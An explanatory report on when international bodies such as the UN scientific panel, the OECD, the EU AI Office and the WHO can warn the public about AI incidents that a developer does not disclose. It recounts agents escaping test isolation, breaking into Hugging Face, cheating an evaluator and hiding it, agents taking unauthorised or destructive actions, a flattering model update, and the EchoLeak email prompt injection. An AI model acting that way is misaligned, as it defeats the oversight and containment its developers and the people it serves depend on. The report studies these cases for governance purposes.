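# International warnings about AI incidents when the developer does not cooperate

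## What a warning needs and what a developer can withhold

International organisations warn the public about dangers in many fields. The World Health Organization, for example, issues alerts about disease outbreaks and falsified medicines. Warnings about artificial intelligence (AI) are newer, and harder in at least one respect, because the company or laboratory that trained a system (its developer) usually controls the records that would explain what went wrong. An international body (an organisation created by states, or one of its organs or expert panels) may therefore have to decide whether to warn people when the developer withholds those records.

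Suppose hospitals in Chile, Kenya and Portugal treat thirty patients for internal bleeding within one month. All the patients take the same blood-thinning drug and say they asked the same AI assistant how much to take. A few kept screenshots showing a dose ten times too high. The doctors write to the developer but get no answer.

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, would call this an AI incident. Under the definition in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), an incident is one or more events in which an AI system causes actual harm, directly or indirectly, because of how people built it, how they used it or how it failed. The harm can be injury to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of human rights or of laws protecting fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights, or damage to property, communities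 or the environment. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to any of these harms. If a pharmacist had caught the wrong dose before anyone swallowed it, the near miss would count as a hazard.

The OECD's definition is broad. It covers misuse and psychological harm, and it does not require showing that the developer made a mistake. Laws tend to be narrower. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) points out that the EU AI Act's definition of a "serious incident" rests mainly on harm that has already happened and leaves out near misses. A body that uses the OECD's terms can therefore speak about events that no developer had a duty to report.

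### Four things a body could say

The mildest option is a general risk assessment: AI assistants make mistakes about drug doses, and people should be careful. Published research and tests on any handful of assistants would support this without reference to the thirty patients.

An alert about a kind of harm goes further by telling the public that patients in several countries have bled after following dosing advice from AI assistants, and that people should check any dose with a pharmacist. The body issuing it needs to know that the patients exist, that they bled and that they had consulted an assistant. Hospital files and interviews can establish all three. A mistake about which assistant they used would do little damage, because the alert doesn't name one.

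An alert that names a product requires attribution, meaning a finding that this system gave the advice. Patients misremember, and screenshots are easy to fake. Another company may also have built its own app on the developer's model and added bad instructions. The body would want to collect several independent transcripts and, if possible, reproduce the wrong answer in its own tests.

A finding of responsibility is the hardest statement to support. For example, a warning might say that an update in March introduced the error, and that the developer knew within a week but left the assistant running. The body would then have to establish what caused the error, what people inside the company knew, and what they should have done.

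Each of these statements needs more evidence about the event than the one before it, though a general risk assessment may still cite hundreds of studies. Even a statement about a specific model can rest on modest evidence. The EU's scientific panel on AI may issue a "qualified alert" when it has reason to suspect a concrete risk, and according to *The Law of Stop* (2026), the official request for access to the model may come afterwards.

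### What the developer holds

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sets out in detail what an investigator would want to see. An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks with software tools, such as a browser or a payment account. The paper borrows from aviation, where investigators trace an accident from the pilot's slip back to the airline's practices, and it sorts the causes of agent incidents into three groups. System factors come from how the developer built the agent, including its training data. Contextual factors come from the situation, such as an unclear request, a broken tool or a web page with false content. Cognitive errors are flaws in what the agent did with its inputs, such as overlooking or misreading something. In the dosing case, the same screenshot could result from a faulty drug table in the training data, a false web page that the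 assistant looked up, or a slip that turned 0.5 into 5.

To tell causes apart, Ezell and colleagues match them to three categories of record: activity logs, system documentation and access, and information about tools. The table follows their scheme, but it adds the developer's internal incident reports and lists the model's weights separately. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and nobody can run or inspect the model independently without them.

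| What the developer holds | Questions it helps to answer | What outsiders lack without it |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs: prompts, material the system read, its written reasoning, answers and actions, with times and user identifiers | What happened; how often; part of why | The full sequence of events, and the number of people who received the same answer |
| System details: exact version, training methods, standing instructions, change logs | Why | A way to tell whether a recent update introduced the fault |
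| Tool access: which tools the system could use, with what permissions, and what they returned | What happened; why | A way to separate a fault in the model from bad data or a broken tool |
| Weights, or close access to the model | Why; whether the fix works | A way to rerun the event on the version that caused it |
| Internal incident reports | Why; whether the fix works; when the developer knew | The company's own diagnosis and its dates |

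Outsiders often start with a decent share of the evidence about what happened. The hospital files establish the bleeding, and the screenshots show some of the advice. Logs would supply the rest of each conversation, including anything the assistant read on the web before it answered, but developers may delete them within weeks. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years where it had detected a policy violation. Both Anthropic and OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, also offered approved customers an arrangement under which they stored nothing by default. A court order had obliged OpenAI to retain consumer chats indefinitely, but that duty ended on 26 September 2025, according to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025). If a developer stays silent for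 two months, the logs may already be gone, so a body that wants them should ask the developer within the first days to preserve them.

A count of thirty patients doesn't show how often the assistant gave dangerous advice, because that depends on how many people asked about the drug. If only forty asked, the advice was nearly always dangerous, but if four million did, the error was rare. Usually only the developer can find out how many asked. OpenAI's European privacy policy, for example, lists the date and time of each request, the user's country and the types of content among the data it collects.

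Public collections of incidents are no substitute for the information a developer can withhold. The OECD's monitor draws on news articles. *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* states that these probably cover only a subset of cases and that the OECD does not verify them. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) coded 18 AI incidents and found a denominator, the total needed to calculate a rate, in only one source, a report by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body. In the institute's tests, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. This does not show how often agents take such actions in ordinary use, because the institute had deliberately switched off some safeguards.

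The developer may not know the number either. In July 2026, some of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI then began to search its records for other misbehaviour. The search covers roughly 50 petabytes of data, according to Reuters' *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity*. The company expected it to take months.

Outside investigators have the most trouble establishing why an incident happened. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) works through an invented case in which a financial firm's AI assistant starts to steer clients towards a fraudulent product. The model's provider has the weights and training data, and traces the behaviour to poisoned training examples with high confidence. The firm has only the logs and other records of its own deployment, so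 it can rule out some explanations but reaches only medium confidence. An outside regulator sees only the outputs. It can show that the harmful behaviour is systematic, but can't tell whether the fault lies in the model or in what people fed into it, and it then learns that the provider has already updated the model. These confidence levels are the paper's own judgements, and nobody has tested the scheme on a body of real investigations. Still, an international body would normally start with the same limited access as the regulator.

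Even full access may not reveal why an incident happened. In April 2025 an OpenAI update made ChatGPT's model excessively flattering, and the cause was not obvious even to OpenAI. Its best hypothesis was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, had caused it together. A model's written reasoning helps, but Ezell and colleagues caution that it does not always match the process that produced the answer. In the incidents that Lemieux and Abouzeid rated, confidence was mostly high about who acted but mostly medium or low about why, even though much of the evidence came from the developers themselves.

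Outsiders can only partly check whether the fix works. They can ask the current version the same dosing questions and see whether it still gives the wrong number, but they can't tell whether the developer removed the cause or only blocked that wording. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI ran a better test, which nobody could repeat without its recording of the agents' activity. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI replayed the recording against its new monitoring system, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents had escaped their isolated test environment and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face.

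Internal reports matter most for judging who is responsible. According to Lemieux and Abouzeid, one of OpenAI's teams had noticed problematic behaviour as early as late May, but escalating it brought no adequate response. Outsiders know this because OpenAI published it.

### Which warnings can go ahead anyway

A general risk assessment doesn't need the material a developer withholds, and an alert about a kind of harm needs evidence only from the patients. An alert can even name a product if transcripts and tests firmly tie the advice to it. Claims about cause and frequency usually do need the developer's records, and a finding of responsibility depends on establishing the cause. A body can therefore warn early if it claims only what it knows. It can write "thirty patients" but not "one user in a thousand", and "after following the advice" but not "because of a faulty update".

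Hugging Face disclosed a break-in on 16 July 2026 and said the model behind it was "still not known". On 20 July, OpenAI linked the attack to its own agents, and it said so publicly the next day.

Outsiders sometimes find part of the cause themselves. In 2025 security researchers discovered EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's office assistant Copilot that allowed an email with hidden instructions to make the assistant reveal confidential data without any action by the user. They reported the flaw, and Microsoft fixed it. Their findings were enough for a useful warning. However, Ezell and colleagues note that the public advisories left out the details needed to pinpoint how and why the assistant complied. Without those details, nobody outside Microsoft could judge whether the patch was adequate.

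### Grades of non-cooperation

A developer can fail to cooperate in several ways, and they leave a body with different evidence.

A developer may be legally free to report nothing. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to report "critical safety incidents", which cover theft of or tampering with model weights that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control that causes death or injury, and certain kinds of deception by a model. Thirty overdoses caused by a model's bad advice would probably not qualify. Lemieux and Abouzeid think that nearly every incident they studied falls outside the law's text. A developer may also not know about a problem until it receives a letter with dates and screenshots. Anthropic's first scan of its own transcripts missed one of four incidents in which its models had reached real outside systems during security tests.

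*A confidential report to one government.* Under EU rules, according to Sidhu and colleagues, developers must report a serious incident within 2 days if it seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, 10 days if it involves a death and 15 days otherwise. California allows 15 days, or 24 hours where there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These reports go to authorities, not to the public, and a health ministry in Nairobi may never see them. Early reports can also lack detail. In the European Commission's template, developers first describe what went wrong and the likely cause, and give the root cause only in the final report.

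*Selective disclosure* is harder to notice, because the developer is publishing something. OpenAI releases reports on misbehaviour by its models, but cautions that they don't show how often it occurs. It also described most of the cases in its review as low severity. Outsiders had little means of checking that description, because the independent evaluators OpenAI and Anthropic had promised to bring in had not yet arrived, according to Mint's *OpenAI is going month by month through rogue AI agent activity*.

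A developer can refuse to share data. When the New York Times demanded ChatGPT users' conversations as evidence in a copyright case, OpenAI asked the court to reject the demand because it would expose private data to the newspaper's lawyers and consultants. Refusal and partial disclosure can be hard to tell apart. In the same dispute, OpenAI offered 20 million conversation logs where the newspaper wanted 120 million, The Decoder reported. The privacy objection has some merit, and a body that faces this objection could ask for less, such as redacted logs or only a count of how many users received the wrong dose.

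An account is *disputed* when the developer has given one, but others disagree with it or the developer later contradicts it. Nobody disputes that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, but explanations of why they did so differ. Hugging Face's investigators think the agents were after the solutions to a test they were taking. METR, an independent evaluation group, found that the agents most often joined in out of curiosity about the scoring program, hoping to trick it. OpenAI reports that most of the agents already had the right answer but wrote in their reasoning that the grader would also check their method, which it did not.

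Anthropic revised its explanation of its four incidents. In July 2026 it attributed the first three mainly to the test set-up, partly because the models' output included statements that they were in a simulation. In September it concluded that the models' reasoning about whether they were in a simulation had been biased. Its account of which models had acted never changed. A July warning that named the models would have remained accurate, but it would have needed a correction six weeks later if it had also repeated Anthropic's explanation.

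## Which international bodies may speak about AI incidents

A body with enough evidence for a warning also needs the authority to issue one. States have general powers, but an international organisation has only those that states have given it, usually in a founding treaty. An expert panel's authority may come only from a resolution by its parent organisation. Few of these texts mention AI incidents, so a body's authority to issue a warning depends largely on how broadly lawyers read them.

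### Implied powers and their limits

The leading case on unwritten powers followed the assassination of Folke Bernadotte, the UN's mediator in Palestine, in September 1948. The General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, whether the UN could claim compensation from a state when one of its agents was harmed on duty. The UN Charter doesn't address this, but the Court held in *Reparation for Injuries Suffered in the Service of the United Nations* (1949) that the UN could. The judges reasoned that the UN sometimes has to send people to dangerous places, and that those people can work there only if the organisation can protect them. An organisation therefore has the powers essential to its functions, even where its charter leaves them out.

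Judge Green Hackworth dissented and wanted a stricter rule. *The doctrine of implied powers of international organizations* quotes his view that an implied power must flow from a power the charter expressly grants and be necessary for using it. Under the majority's test, a health organisation could probably warn about a dangerous AI assistant, because it can hardly protect health while keeping quiet about a threat to it. It could probably do so under Hackworth's test too, if it had an express power to publish health information.

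An organisation's implied powers do not extend beyond its field. In 1993 the World Health Organization (WHO) asked the International Court of Justice whether a state would break international law by using nuclear weapons, given their effects on health and the environment. The Court declined to answer (International Court of Justice, 1996). It cited the "principle of speciality", under which states create each organisation for particular purposes and its powers are limited to those purposes. None of the 22 functions in the WHO's constitution concerned the legality of weapons.

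The Court read the WHO's constitution as allowing the organisation to deal with the health effects of nuclear weapons "or of any other hazardous activity", and to take preventive measures. It raised no objection to the WHO's 1987 report on those effects. The legality of using the weapons was a separate matter, because the effects on health would be the same whether their use was legal or not.

In the case of the thirty patients with internal bleeding, this would let a health body warn that people had bled after following an assistant's advice on doses, and name the assistant if the evidence allowed. The health body should leave others to decide whether the developer broke the EU AI Act. It could say "the developer has not answered our letters", since that fact helps people judge the danger, but it should not say "the developer has violated its duty to report", which is a legal finding.

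Three of the fourteen judges dissented. One of them, Christopher Weeramantry, argued that planning and prevention are part of any health authority's work and that the WHO needed the legal answer to do both, according to the Court's summary, *Advisory Opinion of 8 July 1996* (1996). His argument has some force for AI, because a developer that ignores its legal duties may also be putting patients at risk. But he did not persuade the majority, who also held that questions about weapons and the use of force belong to the UN itself, so a specialised agency would have to be especially careful with an incident involving a military AI system.

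### Protection against defamation suits

A developer may sue over a warning. The International Court of Justice considered a similar case in 1999. Param Cumaraswamy, a Malaysian lawyer, was the UN's special rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers, an unpaid expert who investigated and reported on the subject. In 1995 he told a magazine that one Malaysian court case looked like an obvious example of a party choosing its judge, though he stressed that he had not finished investigating. Companies sued him for defamation in Malaysia, seeking tens of millions of dollars, and the Malaysian courts refused to dismiss the suits at the start.

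The Court found by fourteen votes to one that Cumaraswamy was immune. A 1946 treaty on the UN's privileges protects experts on UN missions from legal proceedings over what they say in the course of the mission. The Court accepted that talking to the press had become a normal part of a rapporteur's work. The UN Secretary-General had concluded that Cumaraswamy spoke in his official role. National courts must give such a conclusion great weight and may set it aside only for the most compelling reasons.

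The companies could still seek compensation from the UN. The Court treated compensation as separate from immunity and said that anyone harmed by a UN agent can bring a claim against the UN, which must provide a way to settle it outside the national courts. A developer that loses customers over a false UN warning could try to bring the same kind of claim.

Similar protection probably extends to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts that the UN set up in 2025. Its members are not UN employees, but neither was Cumaraswamy. The question could easily come up, because the United Nations (2026) offered members for interviews when it released the panel's preliminary report. A post on a member's private blog would be harder to defend as official work. An outside researcher or hospital that supplies evidence for a warning does not gain immunity merely because a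 UN body relies on that evidence.

### The power to publish and the power to compel

A fairly general mandate can be enough for an international body to publish a report on an AI incident, because publishing imposes no duty on the developer. That mandate does not entitle the body to the developer's logs. Forcing a company to hand over records normally takes a law that a court or regulator can enforce. Even the UN Security Council, whose decisions can bind states, would need a government with authority over the company to carry out the order.

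According to The Decoder, METR, the evaluation group that examined the Hugging Face break-in, thinks a thorough investigation needs more than transcripts and model access. Investigators would also need to interview staff and search the training data for signs that similar incidents had occurred during training. A developer can volunteer all of this, but of the bodies below, only the EU could demand a substantial part of it.

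| Body | Mandate | Whom it may address | Can it compel evidence? | Has it named a developer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel on AI | Assess existing research on non-military AI | Governments and the public, without prescribing policy | No | Yes, OpenAI in September 2026 |
| OECD | Economic and social policy, including a public monitor of AI incidents | Member governments and the public | No; members owe it information, companies do not | Yes, in monitor entries that it does not adopt as its own views |
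| UN human rights office | Promote and protect human rights | Governments, companies and the public | No | It has written to AI developers and has named companies in other fields |
| International network of AI institutes | Cooperate on testing and measuring AI | Mainly its own members | No | Its British member has |
| EU | Make and enforce law, including the AI Act | Member states, the public, and developers active in the EU | Yes, with fines | Yes, in an investigation under another law |

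The UN panel has the clearest mandate to speak about AI. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the resolution that created the panel, calls for assessments "synthesizing and analysing existing research". The panel must give the Assembly one summary report a year, "including thematic briefs as it deems necessary". Its members serve in a personal capacity and may consult outside experts informally, but the resolution gives them no power to demand documents from anyone.

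One could read the resolution to mean that thematic briefs belong inside the annual report. The panel evidently reads it more loosely, since it published its first brief in September 2026, before the first full report planned for 2027. The Secretary-General, António Guterres, supported the brief the same day, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*. An organisation's practice can help settle what its founding text means. In the WHO case, though, the Court looked for practice showing that the member states agreed, and the Secretary-General's support does not show that.

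The restriction to "existing research" is probably the tighter limit. If nobody has yet written up the thirty patients, the panel has little to synthesise, though a case report by the doctors would give it some material. The resolution also makes the panel's reports "non-prescriptive", so the panel could presumably say that an assistant gives dangerous doses, but should not tell governments to take the assistant off the market.

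The OECD's monitor is much faster. One of its entries, *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), is dated 21 July, the day OpenAI publicly linked the attack to its agents. Another, *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss*, attributes harm to users to a named model. Both open with a notice that nobody should present their contents as the official position of the OECD or its members, and label their summaries as AI-generated. So the OECD publishes developers' names without vouching for the allegations against them.

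The notice is justified. In August the monitor combined several events in *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026). Its summary describes models from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic attacking outside platforms, "notably Hugging Face". A reader could easily conclude that all three companies' models had attacked Hugging Face, but the agents in that break-in were OpenAI's. A body would therefore have to check the original reports before issuing a warning in its own name.

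The UN human rights office can approach companies directly. On 14 September 2026 its head, Volker Türk, sent a letter to states and AI developers calling for urgent action against "unprecedented risks", according to CNA's *UN calls for 'urgent action' to rein in AI* (2026). The letter was a general warning, but the office has gone further in other fields. In 2020, at the request of the UN Human Rights Council, it published a list of 112 companies with activities linked to Israeli settlements. If states made a similar request about AI, the office could perhaps examine how particular developers affect human rights.

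Governments set up the international network of AI institutes in 2024 without a treaty, and its members mostly cooperate on testing methods. Individual members can make public statements on their own behalf if their governments let them. The UK's AI Security Institute did so on 4 August 2026, when it disclosed that agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had taken unauthorised actions in its cybersecurity tests, as The Indian Express reported in *After incidents involving AI agents*. The institute had caught the behaviour itself, so it did not have to wait for either company's explanation. It would have much less evidence about a similar incident among ordinary users.

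### The EU's alert procedure

The EU differs from the other bodies in the table because its member states have transferred lawmaking powers to it. Its executive, the European Commission, can investigate and fine companies directly. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to use these powers to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can perform many kinds of task.

The EU's scientific panel, which is separate from the UN's, sends its qualified alerts to the AI Office, the Commission's department for AI. Under Article 90 of the Act, the panel may send an alert only when it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a risk at EU level, or that a model is powerful enough to fall under the Act's stricter rules on systemic risk. An alert must describe the facts and the panel's reasons, and give a contact point at the developer. The panel may include information it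 has gathered on its own initiative.

Screenshots from the Portuguese hospital and a series of test questions could therefore go into an alert without help from the developer. A cluster in one country might not amount to a risk at EU level, so the panel would have a better argument if it could reproduce the wrong dose in several languages and show that people across the EU use the same model.

Under Article 91, the Commission can then request the technical documentation that developers have to keep, along with any further information it needs to check compliance. The panel can also ask the Commission to request information for the panel's own work, if access is necessary and proportionate. A developer that ignores a request, or gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

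The AI Office can evaluate the model under Article 92 if the documents aren't enough, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert. The Commission may appoint independent experts, including members of the panel, and request access to the model through its programming interface or other technical means, including source code. This would give investigators a much better chance of finding out why an assistant multiplied a dose by ten, though the old version may no longer be available by then.

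None of these steps is a public warning. The alert goes to the AI Office, and the Act does not require anyone to publish it, so the public might never hear of it. Article 78 also requires the people involved to protect trade secrets and other confidential information, but it preserves the authorities' rights and duties to circulate warnings. The Commission could warn the public about dangerous advice on doses without disclosing the developer's source code.

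The European Commission will name a company before it has reached a finding, as its handling of the chatbot Grok shows. In January 2026 it opened a public investigation of the social network X under the Digital Services Act, an EU law on online platforms, after people had used Grok to make sexualised images of others. Earlier that month it had ordered X to preserve its internal documents about Grok. An international body that fears logs will be lost cannot issue such an order, but it could ask the Commission to consider one where EU law allows it.

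### The UN panel's first brief

The UN panel published *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* on 21 September 2026, as world leaders gathered in New York. It was an advance unedited version, according to the United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The panel was interpreting an incident that the public already knew about. OpenAI had linked the Hugging Face attack to its own agents two months earlier. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) dates OpenAI's technical report and an outside analysis to late August, about four weeks before the panel's brief.

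The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI describes how agents got around network restrictions between May and July and communicated between test runs that should have stayed separate. The agents also cheated an evaluator, tried to hide the cheating, and compromised parts of two companies' systems. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026).

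The panel's immediate lesson was that OpenAI's defences had failed in ordinary ways. Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* quotes the brief's list of the layers that failed: network isolation, credential handling, monitoring and response. The panel was more concerned by its finding that today's training can produce agents that pursue goals nobody gave them, break safety rules they know about and hide their actions. Making such agents more capable could make the problem worse, because they would get better at finding loopholes.

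The panel's only finding about future systems was that stopping these agents does not show that people will keep control of more capable ones. It did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or when one might happen. It reviewed practices in fields such as aviation and nuclear power but made no recommendations, which fits the resolution's demand that it not prescribe policy.

The panel relied on disclosures by OpenAI and Hugging Face, METR's investigation and wider research. OpenAI did not control all the evidence, because Hugging Face, the victim, had its own records of the break-in. Those records could show what the intruders did inside Hugging Face, but only OpenAI's files could show what the agents had written to one another beforehand and how they had tried to hide their cheating.

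OpenAI brought in the outside investigators, as NPR reported in *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (2026). Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe six days of work on the company's premises. They state that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions, except where they say so. But Fortune (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had limited their inquiry to the attack on Hugging Face and had not given them access to the internal model that was largely responsible for starting it. About 10% of the agents' activity logs were missing because OpenAI had not preserved them.

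Wijk and colleagues covered 26 June to 13 July, but the panel's account begins in May, so the panel presumably had to rely on OpenAI's own report for the earlier weeks. NPR also reported that independent researchers had found further incidents which, they say, OpenAI knew about but did not disclose. A panel that can only analyse existing material cannot force a developer to disclose such incidents.

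If OpenAI had refused to release anything, the panel could still have written about a break-in by AI agents and weak security at companies that host AI models. It might not have been able to name OpenAI, because Hugging Face did not know which model was behind the attack when it first disclosed the incident. It would also have had little basis for its gravest finding, which depends on what the agents wrote and concealed. The brief therefore sets a precedent for a UN body to speak about a named developer's incident, but only when the developer has confirmed its role and released much of the evidence.

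In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) objected that the panel treated a failure of corporate oversight mainly as a technical problem with the model and gave too little weight to legal liability. The panel did discuss liability, noting that it is hard to establish what caused an AI incident and what counts as reasonable care. It also said plainly that basic security practices had been overlooked. A scientific panel with no power to question OpenAI's staff would have struggled to say much more about blame. The objection is more persuasive as an argument about which body should investigate next.

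### Where mandatory incident reports go

Legally required incident reports would be especially useful to an international body when a developer won't talk to it, but each law has developers file them with a domestic or EU authority.

In California, developers and members of the public can ​report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and developers are required to. The state may pass a report to its legislature, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government, after weighing the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security. The list of recipients does not include foreign governments or international organisations. The reports are also exempt from California's public records law, so the WHO could not get one by filing a request. From 2027 the office must publish an annual summary of anonymised, aggregated information, which may help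 researchers looking for trends but will come too late to warn a patient about to take the wrong dose.

Sidhu and colleagues note that New York has adopted California's definition of a critical safety incident. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives large developers 72 hours to report such an incident to the state, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A similar law takes effect in Illinois at the start of 2027. It will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster. Audits could reveal problems that a developer has failed to report, but what an international body learns from them will depend on how much the auditors and the state release.

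In the EU, who receives an incident report depends on the kind of system. A developer of a high-risk system, such as certain medical software, reports a serious incident to the authority in the country where it happened, and that authority then notifies the Commission. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models report to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities.

EU law allows more information to be shared abroad than California's does. Under Article 78, the Commission and member states may share confidential information with regulators in other countries if they have an agreement that guarantees adequate confidentiality. Kenya's regulator could receive a report about the Portuguese patients under such an agreement. The article doesn't mention international organisations, so the WHO could not count on receiving the report. If the EU issued a public warning,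 anyone could repeat it, including the WHO.

### Proposals for an international channel

On the day the UN panel published its brief, 22 countries adopted a declaration that AI must remain under human direction and control. dpa-AFX reported that Guterres welcomed the declaration and noted its call for states to explore a new international institution that could set standards and "enable verification". Verification would require some right to check developers' claims, which none of the UN bodies described here has.

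A British proposal deals with incidents more directly. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the UK Prime Minister's Office announced on 30 November that Britain would use its presidency of the G20, the group of major economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" in 2027. It would cover human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. If disclosure means confidential reports to national governments, the compact would largely extend what California and the EU already do. It would help far more if developers had to report to a body that could warn people in every country where the system is used. The G20 has no permanent secretariat, so its members would have to choose or create that body and decide what it may publish.

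## How the World Health Organization warns when a government withholds information

Governments must report certain disease outbreaks to the WHO, which can also question them about outbreaks they have not reported. Governments often have reasons to withhold this information, because news of an outbreak can hurt tourism and exports. The WHO therefore has long experience in warning people when the government with the best evidence does not share it, and it began doing so before its rules expressly provided for such warnings.

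### SARS in 2003

Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), a new and often fatal pneumonia, appeared in Guangdong province in southern China in November 2002. On 10 February 2003, the WHO's Beijing office received an email about a "strange contagious disease" that had supposedly killed more than 100 people there within a week. China reported 305 cases and five deaths the next day, and soon announced that the outbreak was under control. The email probably greatly overstated the deaths, but it was right that a dangerous disease was spreading.

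For weeks China provided little more information. A WHO team reached Beijing in late February but had to wait until April for permission to visit Guangdong. Meanwhile a sick doctor from Guangdong had stayed at a hotel in Hong Kong, and other guests carried the virus to Vietnam, Singapore and Canada. Hospitals there had no reason to hide their patients. The WHO issued a global alert on 12 March, after hospital staff had fallen ill in Hanoi and Hong Kong. Three days later it named the disease and told travellers and airlines which symptoms to look for. On 2 April it advised people to postpone non-essential trips to Hong Kong and Guangdong.

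The WHO also publicly challenged the Chinese government's figures for Beijing. In early April, China's health minister had announced 12 cases in the city. Jiang Yanyong, a retired military surgeon, wrote to journalists that a single military hospital had 60. On 16 April the WHO's experts in Beijing said the true number was probably between 100 and 200. Four days later the government raised its count from 37 to 339 and dismissed the health minister and the city's mayor. The WHO's estimate was too low, but it was much closer to the new count than the government's earlier figure.

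The International Health Regulations then in force dated from 1969 and covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever. They did not provide for alerts based on unofficial reports, so the WHO had to rely on its general powers. It did have experience in checking rumours, and those its staff thought worth checking were seldom baseless. According to *Rumors of disease in the global village*, the WHO put 246 outbreaks on a weekly list between July 1997 and July 1999, typically three days after the first report. It looked into 69 other events without listing them, of which 58 did not meet its criteria, seven remained unresolved, and only four proved unsubstantiated, including two rumours of smallpox.

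In May 2003 the World Health Assembly, in which the WHO's member states make its major decisions, asked the Director-General to take unofficial reports into account and, when necessary, to alert the world after informing the government concerned. In effect, the member states approved what the WHO had already done. In 2004 the WHO's Western Pacific office set up a "rumour surveillance" system, and *Regional event-based surveillance in WHO’s Western Pacific Region* records that it consisted largely of one trainee who scanned the media every day.

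### From a rumour to a public statement

The World Health Assembly adopted new rules in 2005, which took effect in 2007. These rules, the WHO's *International Health Regulations (IHR 2005)* (2005), require each state to run a "focal point", an office the WHO can reach at any hour. A state must notify the WHO within 24 hours of assessing an event that may be a "public health emergency of international concern". Such an emergency is an extraordinary event that endangers other states through the international spread of disease and may need a coordinated response.

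If a state doesn't notify the WHO of a possible health emergency, Article 9 of the International Health Regulations allows the WHO to use other sources, such as news stories or messages from doctors. The WHO must assess these reports using standard epidemiological methods. Before acting on them, it must consult the state concerned and try to get verification. It can proceed even if the attempt fails, so a government cannot block the process by staying silent.

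Most reports do not lead to a public warning. In an average month, staff in the WHO's intelligence unit scan 60,000 pieces of information, find about 1,000 relevant signals and identify 35 new events, according to Hamblion's *IHR Operational Processes*. They post about ten of these events on a secure website for governments and publish about five notices for the public.

To request verification under Article 10, the WHO must tell the state which reports it wants to check. The state then has 24 hours to reply or acknowledge the request and to provide whatever public health information it has. The WHO must also offer to help assess the danger, for instance by sending experts. If the government declined the help, the 2005 text allowed the WHO to share what it knew with other states when the size of the risk justified it, taking the government's views into account.

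Under Article 11 the WHO must send all states, in confidence, the information they need to respond to a risk. But it has to treat information differently depending on where it came from. If a government has itself notified the WHO of an event or consulted it about one, the WHO may not generally pass the details to other governments without its agreement until one of these conditions holds:

- the Director-General has declared an international emergency;
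- the WHO has confirmed that the disease has spread internationally;
- there is evidence that control measures are unlikely to work, or that the state lacks the capacity to carry them out;
- the movement of travellers or goods calls for immediate international controls.

The same protection covers a state's report of a danger it has found abroad through imported or exported cases, but not a rumour from a newspaper or a doctor. A government therefore has some control over who hears about an outbreak only if it reports promptly.

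The conditions for telling the public are narrower. The WHO may publish this protected information only if it is also making it available to governments, other information about the same event is already public, and there is a need for "authoritative and independent information". It must consult the affected state about its plans but doesn't need that state's consent. Under this provision, the WHO can tell every government about an outbreak before it is publicly known, but it can't be the first to tell the public.

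Read strictly, that paragraph covers only information from governments. For unofficial reports, Article 9 refers to the procedure in Article 11. This could mean that the WHO may publish such reports once it has consulted the government, or that the same conditions apply because Article 11 contains no other rule on publication. A cautious lawyer would advise the WHO to meet the conditions anyway.

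In practice the WHO publishes a lot. In 2023 it posted updates on 47 country-specific events on its secure site and published outbreak news on 51 events, according to the WHO's *Implementation of the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024). Presumably most governments don't object, and the narrow wording matters in the few cases where one does.

An emergency declaration under Article 12 is the WHO's strongest warning. The Director-General must consult the affected state, but the state can't veto a declaration. If the two can't agree within 48 hours, the Director-General seeks the views of a committee of experts and then decides. But declarations are too rare to serve as routine early warnings. States reported nearly 5,000 events between 2007 and 2022, by Hamblion's count, and the WHO declared seven emergencies.

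### Late and empty replies

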